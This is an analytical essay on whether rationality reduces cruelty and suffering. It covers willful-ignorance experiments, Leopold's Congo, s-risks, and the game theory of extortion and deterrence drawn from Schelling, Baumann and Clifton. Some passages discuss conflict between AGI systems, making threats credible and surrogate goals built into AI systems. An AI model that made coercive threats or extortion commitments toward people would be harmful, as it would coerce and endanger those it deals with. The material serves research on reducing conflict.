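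Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed the standard experiment on avoided knowledge. Players chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. When they knew that A would give another person $1 and B would give that person $5, 74 per cent chose B. Other players knew only that there was an even chance that the other person's amounts were swapped, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these players, 44 per cent didn't click, and only 37 per cent of those for whom the amounts had not been swapped chose B.

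A rational player has no reason to avoid clicking to see which option pays the other person more, unless she wants an excuse. Suppose she values each dollar for the other person at *v* dollars of her own. If she knows that B would cost her $1 and give the other person $4 more, she will choose it when *v* is above a quarter. If she doesn't know, both options give the other person $3 on average, so she will take the extra dollar for herself. Because their interests conflict half the time, clicking is worth ½(4*v* − 1) to her when *v* is above a quarter, and she should click. If she cares less than that about the other person, clicking is worth nothing to her, and she has no reason either to do it or to avoid it.

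Later researchers have repeatedly found the same behaviour. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, were concerned that clicking to reveal the information took a small effort, so they had students open one of two folders, marked to reveal the other person's payment or not to reveal it. Slightly more than half chose not to know, but the experiment had just 54 students, including those who only received money. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 45 per cent of 3,332 people stayed ignorant, with rates from 16 to 73 per cent across studies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger meta-analysis of 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent did. It also found that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

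Not all of these people were looking for an excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) repeated the experiment but gave each player's own payment to a third person. Players could no longer gain by being selfish, so they needed no excuse, but many still didn't look. Across four studies with 4,626 people, Exley and Kessler concluded that the wish to protect one's image explained at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance. Laziness, inattention and confusion may explain much of the rest, and greater rationality could well remove those.

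*Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Epperson, 2021) reports an experiment, conducted with Andreas Gerster, in which about 30 per cent of students put a negative value on information about intensive farming, meaning they would pay to avoid it. Students who received the information chose meat about 12 percentage points less often in the laboratory and 6 to 9 points less often in university canteens. The published version, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (Epperson and Gerster, 2026), adds that people who had wanted to avoid the information responded to it especially strongly. They evidently weren't indifferent, although the effect of the information disappeared within two weeks.

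Good intentions may fade just as quickly. In research by Rethink Priorities, a documentary made viewers much more likely to say they would eat fewer animal products, but it apparently didn't change what they ate.

A better-informed agent would lose the excuse of not knowing. If it cared at all, it might then act differently, but an agent with no concern never needed the excuse. Intelligence can also help people stay ignorant, as when a buyer arranges never to receive reports from his suppliers' farms. Such avoidance can be selective. Leach and colleagues (2022) found in *Unpalatable truths* that people committed to eating meat were quicker than others to close pop-up messages about the minds of the animals they ate, but treated messages about pets' minds much as others did.

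### Rubber from the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium can't have needed much more information to know that people were suffering in the Congo. He ruled it as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, and missionaries complained for years about how his agents obtained rubber. Bicycle and car tyres had created an enormous demand for rubber, and the agents forced villagers to collect it from wild vines. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands delivered enough, and flogged or shot people who fell short. Millions may have died, but nobody took a census early enough to be sure.

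The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* treats slavery, apart from corporal punishment, as by-product suffering. That exception is large. In Leopold's Congo, hunger and exhaustion were by-products, but his agents also used flogging and hostage-taking to coerce people to work. Leopold tolerated both kinds of suffering because he was indifferent to them. He would presumably have accepted willing workers at the same price, but paying a proper wage, the painless method, would have taken much of his profit.

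Knowledge did help once it reached people who already cared, because it gave them a reason to act against Leopold even though it had not changed his values. E. D. Morel, a shipping company clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that the villagers were getting almost nothing in return. In 1904 the British government published a report by its consul Roger Casement, who had collected testimony from victims. Leopold paid for favourable press coverage, but his own commission of inquiry confirmed the main charges, and in 1908 Belgium took the colony from him under foreign and domestic pressure.

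At about the same time, plantations in South-East Asia began to produce large amounts of cheaper rubber. The price fell steeply after 1910, and wild rubber was soon hardly worth collecting. The two causes are difficult to separate, but later events suggest that plantation rubber mattered a great deal. When Japan captured the Asian plantations during the Second World War, the Belgian authorities again made Congolese villagers gather wild rubber. In the meantime, they had also forced people to grow cotton, for which there was no cheaper substitute.

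### Paying people who don't care

People who care about suffering can sometimes pay others to stop causing it. If stunning costs the fish farmer 0.4 cents per fish and his neighbours offer him 0.5 cents per fish to do it, he gains 0.1 cents per fish and should accept. An indifferent person would accept less than a sadist, who would also want compensation for his lost pleasure. Greater rationality should make such bargains more common, because both sides would be better at noticing them.

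Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different values might share the future, describes how trade could improve the welfare of digital minds. Most people may care little about the welfare of such minds, but if improving it is cheap enough, a minority who care could pay the rest to do it. The essay also suggests that very advanced AI could find such bargains and make contracts nobody could break.

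Preventing the suffering can still cost too much. Our World in Data suggests that farmers raise more than 60 billion chickens a year in factory farms. At Sentient Media's figure of two dollars per chicken, switching to slower-growing breeds would cost $120 billion a year. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give about $50 billion a year to all causes. The actual cost of switching may be lower, but each donor would still prefer someone else to pay.

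The people who care also need something to offer. If a few people hold nearly all the power, there may be none among them who care, and the victims usually have nothing to trade. A majority could ban the arrangements that a minority wants to pay for. Payment also gives an unscrupulous person a reason to threaten to cause suffering he would not otherwise have caused.

Even a successful bargain can make the wrong people pay. When Belgium took over the Congo, it assumed the colony's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices, with the money to come from the Congo.

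### By-products on a cosmic scale

A risk of very large future suffering, or s-risk, is called incidental if the suffering would be a side effect of something else that powerful agents want. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes incidental s-risks from those involving suffering that someone causes deliberately and natural suffering that nobody causes. Its examples of incidental s-risks include vast numbers of digital minds doing the work of a civilisation spread across many stars.

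The Center argues that a disaster of this kind would be unlikely by default if engineers could very easily design these minds not to suffer. That is true if the people in charge care at least a little about the suffering. If they don't care at all, the painless design must cost no more than the painful one, because even a tiny saving on each mind would be enough to make them choose the painful design trillions of times.

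Greater wealth might lead people who care only a little about others to do more for them. Forethought notes that people who already have everything they want for themselves may spend more of their money on others. However, billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of their fortunes' expected annual earnings, and very rich people might always want more for themselves, such as another galaxy.

In some cases there may be no painless substitute. A civilisation might try to predict what kinds of aliens it will meet by simulating the evolution of life on other planets in enough detail to create animals that can suffer. Removing the animals' pain could make the prediction less accurate. People who love untouched nature might spread real wildlife to new planets. To prevent the animals from starving or eating one another, they would have to interfere with the nature they wanted to be untouched.

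## When does threatening suffering pay, and does intelligence make threats rarer?

Neighbours who pay a fish farmer to stun his fish give others a reason to threaten to make fish suffer. Suppose a man with no interest in farming buys a tank of fish and tells the neighbours that he will let the fish suffocate unless they pay him. He wants the neighbours to fear the suffering. He doesn't enjoy it, think the fish deserve it or save money by it.

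If someone threatens to hurt fish unless people pay him, and they pay, no fish suffers. Unlike sadism or retribution, coercion can succeed completely without making anyone suffer. More intelligent agents might make more threats and still cause less suffering, if they rarely had to carry them out. Or they might make fewer but much worse threats.

### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted brute force with the power to hurt. An army that storms a hill only needs to be stronger than the defenders, and what the defenders want doesn't matter. Hurting people "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", so it is useful only if it changes what they choose to do. Schelling's example is a hold used in unarmed combat that hurts only when the opponent resists. A man who has knocked his opponent out must drag him to jail, but with this hold he can make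 the opponent walk there.

Victims give in to threats to avoid future pain. Schelling concluded that violence is most successful "when it is threatened and not used", although people often hurt others in public to show that they can. The threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, and Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards. A low level of violence can therefore mean either that threats are rare or that they are working very well.

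The victim of a threat must also believe that complying will prevent the harm. A hostage who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. An obvious sadist is therefore a poor extortionist, because his victims will suspect that he means to hurt them anyway. Schelling pointed out that if our opponent's pain were our greatest delight, and our satisfaction his greatest woe, we would simply hurt each other. Coercion can work only if the victim loses less by giving in than by suffering, and the threatener prefers the concession to the suffering.

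### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and each dollar matters to them as much as any other. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's $10,000, but pressing it costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Let *p* be the probability Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. Refusing costs him *p* × $10,000 on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he gains by paying if *p* is above 10 per cent. This assumes that she will leave him alone afterwards.

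Now suppose that Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. If he pays with probability *q*, her average gain in dollars from threatening him is

1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*)

This is positive if *q* is above one third, so extortion can be profitable even when most victims refuse. If Alice threatens a hundred people like Bob and forty pay, she collects $40,000 and spends $30,000 punishing the other sixty. She makes a profit of $10,000, and the punishments destroy $600,000.

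More generally, suppose Alice demands *D*, threatens harm *H*, and would lose *C* by carrying out the threat. Bob gains by paying when *p* is above *D*/*H*, and Alice gains by threatening when *q* is above *C*/(*C* + *D*). Extortion can therefore be much more or less attractive depending on *D*, *H* and *C*.

| Version of the story | Bob gains by paying if he thinks the chance of execution is above | Alice gains by threatening if the chance that Bob pays is above |
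|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 33% |
| Alice demands $5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Pressing the button costs Alice only $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Bob is certain to retaliate | 9% | 71% |

In the last row, which comes from Baumann, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, pressing hers costs her $2,500 in total and costs him $11,000, which leaves him in debt. Retaliation gives Bob slightly more reason to pay, but it gives Alice much more reason not to threaten him. Baumann suggests that possible retaliation, for example through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

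Greater intelligence could change these numbers in either direction, since it might help Alice hurt Bob with less loss to herself or help Bob find a better way to retaliate.

Alice can also make up for weak credibility by threatening something worse. If Bob stood to lose something worth $1 million to him, he would gain by paying $1,000 if he thought the chance that she meant it was above one in a thousand. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1980) argues that a deterrent threat can't be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat large enough to succeed is never carried out. Someone who cares only about results therefore has little reason to threaten moderately if he is sure the threat will work. If he isn't sure, a larger threat also risks more harm, because it may fail and be carried out.

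### What happens when Bob refuses?

Suppose Alice and Bob are both rational, they will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear about their dealings. Suppose also that Alice hasn't bound herself to carry out her threat. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would cost her $500 and could no longer get her the $1,000. As Schelling put it, the purpose of the threat is gone. If Bob knows that Alice thinks this way, he will refuse, and if she knows that he knows, she won't bother to threaten him.

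This is the most direct way rationality could prevent threatened suffering. Alice might press the button to get even if she is angry, but if she is calm and wants only money, she has no reason to press it. However, she does have a reason to plan ahead and make sure that she will have a reason to press it.

Her reputation may give her enough reason to carry out the threat. Destroying Bob's money is worth the $500 if it would persuade one later victim to pay $1,000 instead of refusing. If she expects no later victims, she could leave $600 with a lawyer and instruct him to give it away if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Sparing Bob would then cost her more than ruining him. Schelling suggested contracts of this kind with third parties, as well as hiring an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat.

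A threatener can also divide a threat into small parts. Schelling observed that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. Each day without heat is easy for the landlord to inflict and shows the tenant that more will follow.

Some people need no such arrangements because others already believe that they would carry out a threat whatever the consequences. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling retells a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A maker of explosives walks around London carrying a bomb, with a finger on the detonator. He explains that the police do not arrest him because they believe he would set it off, even though he would die. A reputation for vengefulness can make threats credible in the same way.

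Schelling concluded that being fully rational, or being thought so, doesn't always help, and this is also true for the person receiving a threat. Someone who can't understand a threat can't respond to it, so there is little point in making it. According to Schelling, Western diplomats had trouble threatening Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, because they weren't sure he took in their warnings. Similarly, kidnappers can't collect a ransom if they can't reach the victim's family. An intelligent, well-informed and easily contacted person lacks this protection and must find another way to discourage threats.

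### Refusing on principle

Bob could bind himself too. He might announce publicly that he will never pay an extortionist, so that he would lose face if he did. If Alice believes him, threatening him can only cost her money. Baumann's example is the United States, which has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists.

Bob may have a good reason to keep his word and refuse to pay even after Alice has threatened him, because paying her may encourage others to threaten him too. If nine more people would each demand and get $1,000 once they heard that he had paid, paying Alice would eventually cost him everything he has.

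His announcement works only if it reaches Alice before she commits herself. Suppose she will leave him alone if she hears it in time, and will otherwise bind herself and threaten him. Staying silent and paying would lose him $1,000, while announcing a refusal and sticking to it would lose him $10,000 whenever the message failed to arrive in time. Leaving aside its effect on later extortionists, the announcement is worth making only if its chance of reaching her in time is above 90 per cent. Schelling made the same point: a show of obstinacy is useful only before the threatener commits herself.

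If both bind themselves at the same moment, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses everything. Both would have been better off if she had never threatened him, or if he had paid. Still, going ahead was reasonable for Alice if she thought the chance that Bob would pay was above one third, and for Bob if he was confident enough that she would hear him before she committed. Schelling thought that awareness of this danger would deter people from committing, but it could also make them hurry to commit first.

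Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a less drastic policy, based on an idea of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bob should give in at random, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. If he pays 30 per cent of the time, a committed Alice collects $1,000 with probability 0.3 and spends $500 with probability 0.7, so she loses $50 on average. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $7,300 on average, instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

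Bob could give in more often if carrying out the threat were worse for Alice. Samin's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who won't swerve gets 5 if the other does and −100 if they crash, while a fair arrangement would give each driver 2. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time, because refusing to swerve would then be worth only 1.85 on average, which is less than the fair 2.

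This policy requires Bob to know how much it would cost Alice to carry out her threat. If pressing the button costs her only $100, Bob's 30 per cent chance of giving in means she gains $230 on average by threatening him. Samin advises people who know nothing about a threatener's costs and benefits to refuse, but refusing brings back the risk of losing everything.

Samin thinks that smart agents would rarely threaten anyone who followed such a policy. One reader objects that the threatener is in the same position as the target. Bob wants to commit to a policy whatever Alice does, so that she has to adapt to him, but Alice has the same reason to commit to always carrying out her threats. Something else must favour one side, such as the ability of many targets to cooperate. The objection seems logically right to me, since nothing in the idea of rationality determines who adapts to whom.

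Better prediction doesn't determine whether threats work either. Baumann imagines a threatener, Alice, and a target, Bob, who can read each other's minds perfectly. Bob's firm refusal would deter Alice, but Alice's firm commitment to her threat would make Bob give in, and Baumann sees no obvious solution. If only Alice can read minds, Bob may have the advantage, because he can commit to never giving in, knowing that she will see it, while she has no way to show him her own commitment.

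Refusing to give in to any threat would also mean defying some threats that most people approve of. Samin argues that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter people, because they would ignore it. Another reader answers that a smart citizen still shouldn't ignore the police, because the state gains by making an example of him. Unlike Alice in the simplest version of her story, the state has a reputation to maintain. If Samin were right, greater intelligence would weaken deterrence by the courts as well as extortion by criminals.

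### When would capable agents carry threats out?

When a threat succeeds, the threatened suffering doesn't happen, so the worst outcomes depend on threats that fail. The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about wars in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fighting destroys things that both sides could have kept, so unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake, both would be better off agreeing at the start to whatever division the war would have produced.

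Fearon illustrated this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Rational people who fight must have failed to find or keep such an agreement, and Fearon looked for reasons they might fail.

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, only three things can lead rational agents into a conflict that they all regret: private information, an inability to commit to peace, or a failure to coordinate, typically through incompatible commitments. Clifton treats spite separately because an agent spiteful enough to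 prefer the conflict wouldn't regret it.

**Private information.** In Fearon's example, if both sides are certain they would win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Fully rational people with the same information wouldn't disagree like this, so at least one side must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival has little reason to believe it.

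Alice's hundred victims show how this leads to threats being carried out. She would rather not spend $30,000 punishing people who refuse, but she can't tell in advance who they are. The victims can't tell whether she means it, because a bluffer would say the same things. If only one in twenty people who make such threats carries them out, Bob is right to refuse, even though he will occasionally lose everything.

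Greater intelligence should make executed threats rarer, but better information can also make successful threats more common. If Alice could identify the forty people who would pay, she would threaten only them and destroy nothing. Her profit would rise from $10,000 to $40,000, which would give her and others more reason to take up extortion.

Clifton suggests that AI systems could prove their intentions by letting others inspect copies of them. Once such proof is possible, agents may have to provide it. The most determined agents have a reason to prove their determination, which makes those who offer no proof look less determined, so the next most determined then have a reason to offer it too. But an agent may refuse inspection if it would expose a weakness, such as reliance on a weapon that works only while it is secret. Clifton proposes letting the copies inspect each other and report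 only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

Rivals may be unable to inspect one another when it matters most. AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do so, and one that spent time making itself transparent might fall behind a rival that didn't. Very complex civilisations might have to run resource-intensive simulations of one another to learn how willing the other is to fight.

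**Inability to commit to peace.** Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would promise to keep quiet, but he can't make the promise binding. Schelling suggested an extreme solution in which the prisoner commits a crime in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him into silence.

Bob faces a similar problem after he pays, because Alice still has the button. If she can't convincingly promise to leave him alone, his $1,000 may buy only a few days of safety, so he has less reason to pay. If he refuses and she has bound herself to punish a refusal, she will ruin him, even though a lasting agreement would have suited them both.

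Fearon thought commitment problems also explain why a declining state might attack a rising one. The rising state may offer generous terms, but it can't guarantee it will still honour them when it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to a state that is about to develop AI far more capable than any human. Its rivals might attack first because they couldn't rely on its promises once it had the AI. So a rapid increase in one side's capability can create a commitment problem, even if greater capability would eventually help solve it.

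More capable agents might write contracts that nobody could break, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This would help Bob, since Alice could commit to destroying the button once he had paid, but the same ability would let her commit to pressing it if he didn't pay.

Clifton warns that a partial improvement in commitment could increase the losses from conflict. If Alice can't commit to carrying out her threats, they aren't credible, and everyone keeps their money. If she gains that ability but still can't tell who will pay, she threatens a hundred people and ruins the sixty who refuse. Perfect commitment and perfect disclosure together would prevent this loss, but agents would probably have to pass through many less perfect stages first.

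If Alice and Bob make incompatible commitments at the same moment, greater credibility makes disaster more certain, because each is more firmly committed. Clifton points out that even agents with excellent powers of commitment and disclosure sometimes have to commit before they know what others have done.

Agents could soften their commitments by adding conditions. For example, two states might each demand most of a disputed territory, but commit to drawing lots if their demands conflict. Clifton describes a series of such fallbacks, each taking effect if the one before it fails. Agents with more foresight are more likely to add them. But a good fallback also makes an excessive initial demand less risky, so both sides might demand more than they otherwise would.

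Intelligence could make threats rarer or more common through these mechanisms. It helps agents discover what others will do and design agreements, but it also helps them make threats they can't withdraw. The order in which agents acquire these abilities could matter more than how intelligent they eventually become.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

Some researchers accept that threats may continue and try to make carrying them out harmless. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent could add a "meaningless" goal, hoping that others will threaten it instead of the agent's other goals. Caspar Oesterheld proposed these surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first wrote about them publicly the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

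Suppose Bob could make himself care about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere of one exact size as much as he cares about keeping his $10,000. If making the sphere would cost Alice $490, she will threaten to make it rather than threaten to press the button, because making it is $10 cheaper and the threat frightens Bob equally. He pays as often as before. If something goes wrong and she carries out the threat, he is very upset but keeps his $10,000. The advantage would be far greater if the original threat had been to torture someone.

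The surrogate has to suit the threatener, or she will ignore it. If making the sphere costs Alice $510, or Bob minds it noticeably less than losing his money, she will go back to the button. If it costs her only $50, she will certainly choose the sphere, but extortion then becomes worthwhile when Bob's chance of paying is above 5 per cent instead of 33 per cent, so his new goal makes him more vulnerable to extortion.

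Bob therefore needs to know Alice's costs quite precisely, and she knows them much better than he does. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, including costs such as damage to the threatener's reputation. Torturing someone might turn other people against Alice, while making a sphere would not, but Bob may be unable to judge how much she cares about that. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles.

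Baumann admits that Bob would still pay even with a perfect surrogate goal, so extortionists could still use the goal to grow richer and more powerful. People would also find it very hard to make themselves care about a sphere. The proposal is more realistic for AI systems, if designers can choose the systems' goals.

### Threatening the compassionate

The man with the tank of fish can extort money only from people who care about fish. If a neighbour would pay up to $100 to spare them, he can demand nearly $100 from her, and if she cared twice as much, he could demand nearly twice as much. An intelligent extortionist who threatened to make others suffer would therefore look for the most compassionate people he could find.

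Compassionate people may also find it harder to refuse. Bob risks his own money when he refuses to pay Alice, but the fish suffer if the neighbours refuse to pay for them, so an extortionist may reasonably doubt that the neighbours will keep refusing. Their compassion also rules out some forms of retaliation, such as threatening to hurt the man's dog.

They could pretend not to care, but they would lose the chance to pay real farmers to treat their fish better. A more sensible policy is to pay only people who would have caused the suffering anyway. Baumann similarly distinguishes trade from extortion by comparing each with what the agent would have done by default. The farmer suffocates fish because it is cheaper, so paying him to stop is a trade, whereas the man with the tank is practising extortion because he bought his fish to threaten the neighbours. The two can be hard to tell apart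 in practice, because a farmer who had already decided to buy a stunning machine has a reason to hide it.

Forethought discusses the same problem for a whole civilisation. If groups with different values share the future, someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Whether or not the person threatened gives in, they will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to others even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

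Executed threats could do damage out of proportion to the resources they use. Suppose a civilisation spends 99 per cent of its resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats, and that a unit of resources can produce a hundred times as much bad as good. The civilisation then produces 99 units of good and 100 of bad, so the bad outweighs the good. The ratio might be this high because suffering takes fewer resources to create than happiness, or because suffering matters more. If neither is true, executed threats would have to use a large share of resources to do comparable damage.

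This shows how much could depend on preventing executed threats, but not how likely they are. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in much depth and that few people publish on the subject, partly because learning about such threats may encourage people to make them. A threat to harm animals or digital minds works only on someone who cares about them and has something worth taking. An extortionist who wants money from an ordinary government would probably do better to threaten its voters.

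Compassionate people might find allies among those who don't share their concern. Most people may be indifferent to the suffering of fish but still dislike extortion. Baumann argues that disapproval of extortion in general protects people with unusual values better than disapproval of any particular harm. People who don't know whether they will be the threatener or the victim have a reason to support measures against extortion, because it destroys more than it gains, but each would still prefer others to do the work.

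Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. Those who expect to make threats but never receive them have little reason to support such a system.

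## Does conspicuous cruelty achieve its purpose?

Rulers, gangs and armies often hurt one person to influence thousands of others, and make sure that the others hear of it. After Cesare Borgia conquered the Romagna in northern Italy, his governor there, Remirro de Orco, pacified the region so harshly that its people hated him. In December 1502 Borgia had Remirro killed and his body left in two pieces in the square at Cesena, beside a bloody knife. Niccolò Machiavelli wrote in *The Prince* that the sight left the people both satisfied and stunned.

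Machiavelli thought a ruler used cruelty well if he committed it all "at one blow", needed it for his own security, and continued afterwards only if his subjects benefited. He used it badly if he started with a little and kept adding more. Machiavelli's model was Agathocles, who seized Syracuse in 317 BC by calling the leading citizens to a meeting and ordering his soldiers to kill them. Agathocles then ruled for almost thirty years. The advice makes some sense, because people who believe the killing is over can go back to work, while people who expect more have a reason to attack first.

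Machiavelli also argued that a few harsh examples can be merciful, because executions harm a few people while disorder harms everyone. In his example, Florence let feuding factions destroy the town of Pistoia because it wanted to avoid a reputation for cruelty, whereas Borgia's cruelty brought peace to the Romagna. But this argument assumes that executions prevent disorder, and a handful of examples isn't enough to show that they do. Oliverotto, who took the city of Fermo by murdering his uncle and its leading citizens at a banquet, lasted a year before Borgia had him strangled. Borgia himself lost most of his conquests soon after his father, the pope, died in 1503.

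### Cheap policing

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker gave a more precise reason for making examples of a few people. His essay *Crime and Punishment* treats criminals as people who weigh the likely gains from a crime against the likely losses, as they would with any other job. On this account, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the penalty.

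Suppose a ruler wants to discourage smuggling, and measures each penalty by how many silver coins a smuggler would pay to avoid it. She can hire enough customs officers to catch half of all smugglers, and give each smuggler caught a penalty of 200. Or she can dismiss nearly all the officers, catch one smuggler in a hundred, and give him a penalty of 10,000. If smugglers care only about the expected penalty, the two policies deter them equally. Suppose 1,000 people still smuggle under either policy.

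| | Many officers | Few officers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture | 50% | 1% |
| Penalty | 200 | 10,000 |
| Expected penalty | 100 | 100 |
| Smugglers punished | 500 | 10 |
| Total of all penalties | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A ruler who ignores suffering and wants cheap policing will employ few officers. She will also prefer torture to prison, because torture needs no cells.

Becker's reasoning doesn't depend on her indifference, though. He wrote the total loss to society as

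*L* = *D* + *C* + *bpfO*

Here *D* is the net damage from crime, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the penalty, *O* is the number of offences, and *b* converts the offender's loss into a loss to society. *b* is about 0 for a fine, because someone else gets the money, and more than 1 for torture or prison. If the ruler halves *p* and doubles *f*, the last term stays the same and only *C* falls. So a ruler who counted every smuggler's pain would also choose the extreme penalty, unless she thought it worse to concentrate 10,000 units of suffering on one man than to spread them over fifty.

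Becker suggested that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely while catching so few criminals. He didn't think the policy was always best. Judges and juries may refuse to convict people when the penalty is extreme, which lowers *p* further. Smugglers who like taking risks may also mind a penalty of 10,000 only thirty times as much as a penalty of 200. The extreme policy then deters them no better than an expected penalty of 60 would, and the ruler would do better to catch more of them and punish them less.

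Extreme penalties for small crimes also remove the reason to avoid larger ones. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that if a thief will lose his hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. If minor assault is punishable by death, an attacker has nothing more to lose by killing his victim, and he may even gain by it. For example, if a robber faces death if convicted, and the chance of conviction is 10 per cent if his victim can identify him but 5 per cent if she is dead, killing her halves his expected penalty.

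Stigler concluded that the expected penalty has to rise at least as fast as the expected gain from the crime. A ruler can achieve this by making the penalties for small crimes milder, or by punishing large crimes with something worse than death, as England did for centuries when it hanged thieves and disembowelled traitors. The need for a scale of penalties is therefore a reason to avoid extreme cruelty for petty theft, but not a reason to avoid it altogether.

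### Do severe penalties deter people?

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence on whether criminals respond more to the certainty of punishment or to its severity. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing, because most older work couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

The best evidence that severe punishment deters crime comes from California, where a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time served, but the first had about 20 per cent fewer arrests afterwards. The threat deterred people, though the cost of imprisonment was probably far greater than the savings from reduced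 crime.

Other increases in severity had no clear effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, didn't noticeably reduce those crimes. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult penalties put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car about five percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

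A short, certain punishment can work very well. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was imminent jail, even briefly. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence deters people, but that each further increase adds less.

The evidence for policing is stronger. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to deter, rose less. In Washington, crime near the National Mall fell when terrorism alerts brought in perhaps 50 per cent more police. In an experiment that doubled patrols in high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When police prevent a robbery by being visible, there is no robber to punish, so this kind of deterrence can reduce both crime and suffering.

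*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) similarly ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), even very harsh punishment deters people poorly if they think they are unlikely to be caught. Harsh punishment with a low chance of capture is the policy that Becker's ruler found so cheap.

These results don't prove that cruelty has no deterrent effect. They mostly come from comparing long prison sentences with longer ones, and no trial has compared public torture with fines. Research on the death penalty doesn't settle the question either. The National Academy of Sciences, cited by the National Institute of Justice, found that research uninformative about whether executions raise homicide rates, lower them or have no effect. Nagin also limits his conclusion to the certainty of *capture*. Someone who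 is arrested can lose his job and his friends' respect whatever the judge decides, which may partly explain why capture matters so much.

Offenders respond weakly to severity, and the reason affects whether greater rationality would make severe punishment work better. If they enjoy risk, becoming more rational wouldn't change their response. But if they don't think about small chances, or can't picture the tenth year of a sentence, more rational offenders would take extreme penalties more seriously, and severe punishment might work better than it does now.

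### Cruelty as proof

A ruler who tortures a rebel may want to show her audience that she is ruthless. Anyone can claim to be ruthless, so a claim proves little. An act is better proof if ruthless people lose less by doing it than they gain from being believed, while people who only pretend to be ruthless would lose more than they gain. Economists and biologists call this costly signalling.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this idea to criminals in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). A gang that needs to know whether a recruit is an undercover policeman can tell him to commit a serious crime. A real criminal may not mind much, but a policeman who did it would ruin the case and go to prison himself. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone spent years inside a New York Mafia family, and the FBI ended the operation in 1981 after the family told him to kill someone.

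For a test like this, the victim's suffering is often incidental. The gang wants the recruit to do something that a policeman can't, and a robbery in which nobody is hurt might serve almost as well. Gambetta also described criminals who give each other incriminating information, so that either can ruin the other for talking. Schelling proposed the same arrangement for the kidnapper and his prisoner. It can replace violence as a proof of loyalty if the information is hard to fake.

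Better information can also replace violence as a proof of toughness. Gambetta argued that prisoners fight partly because they don't know who would win. Once everyone knows an inmate's record, he has less need to prove himself. On this account, a prison full of strangers should see more fights than one whose inmates know each other well, even if the strangers are no more violent by nature.

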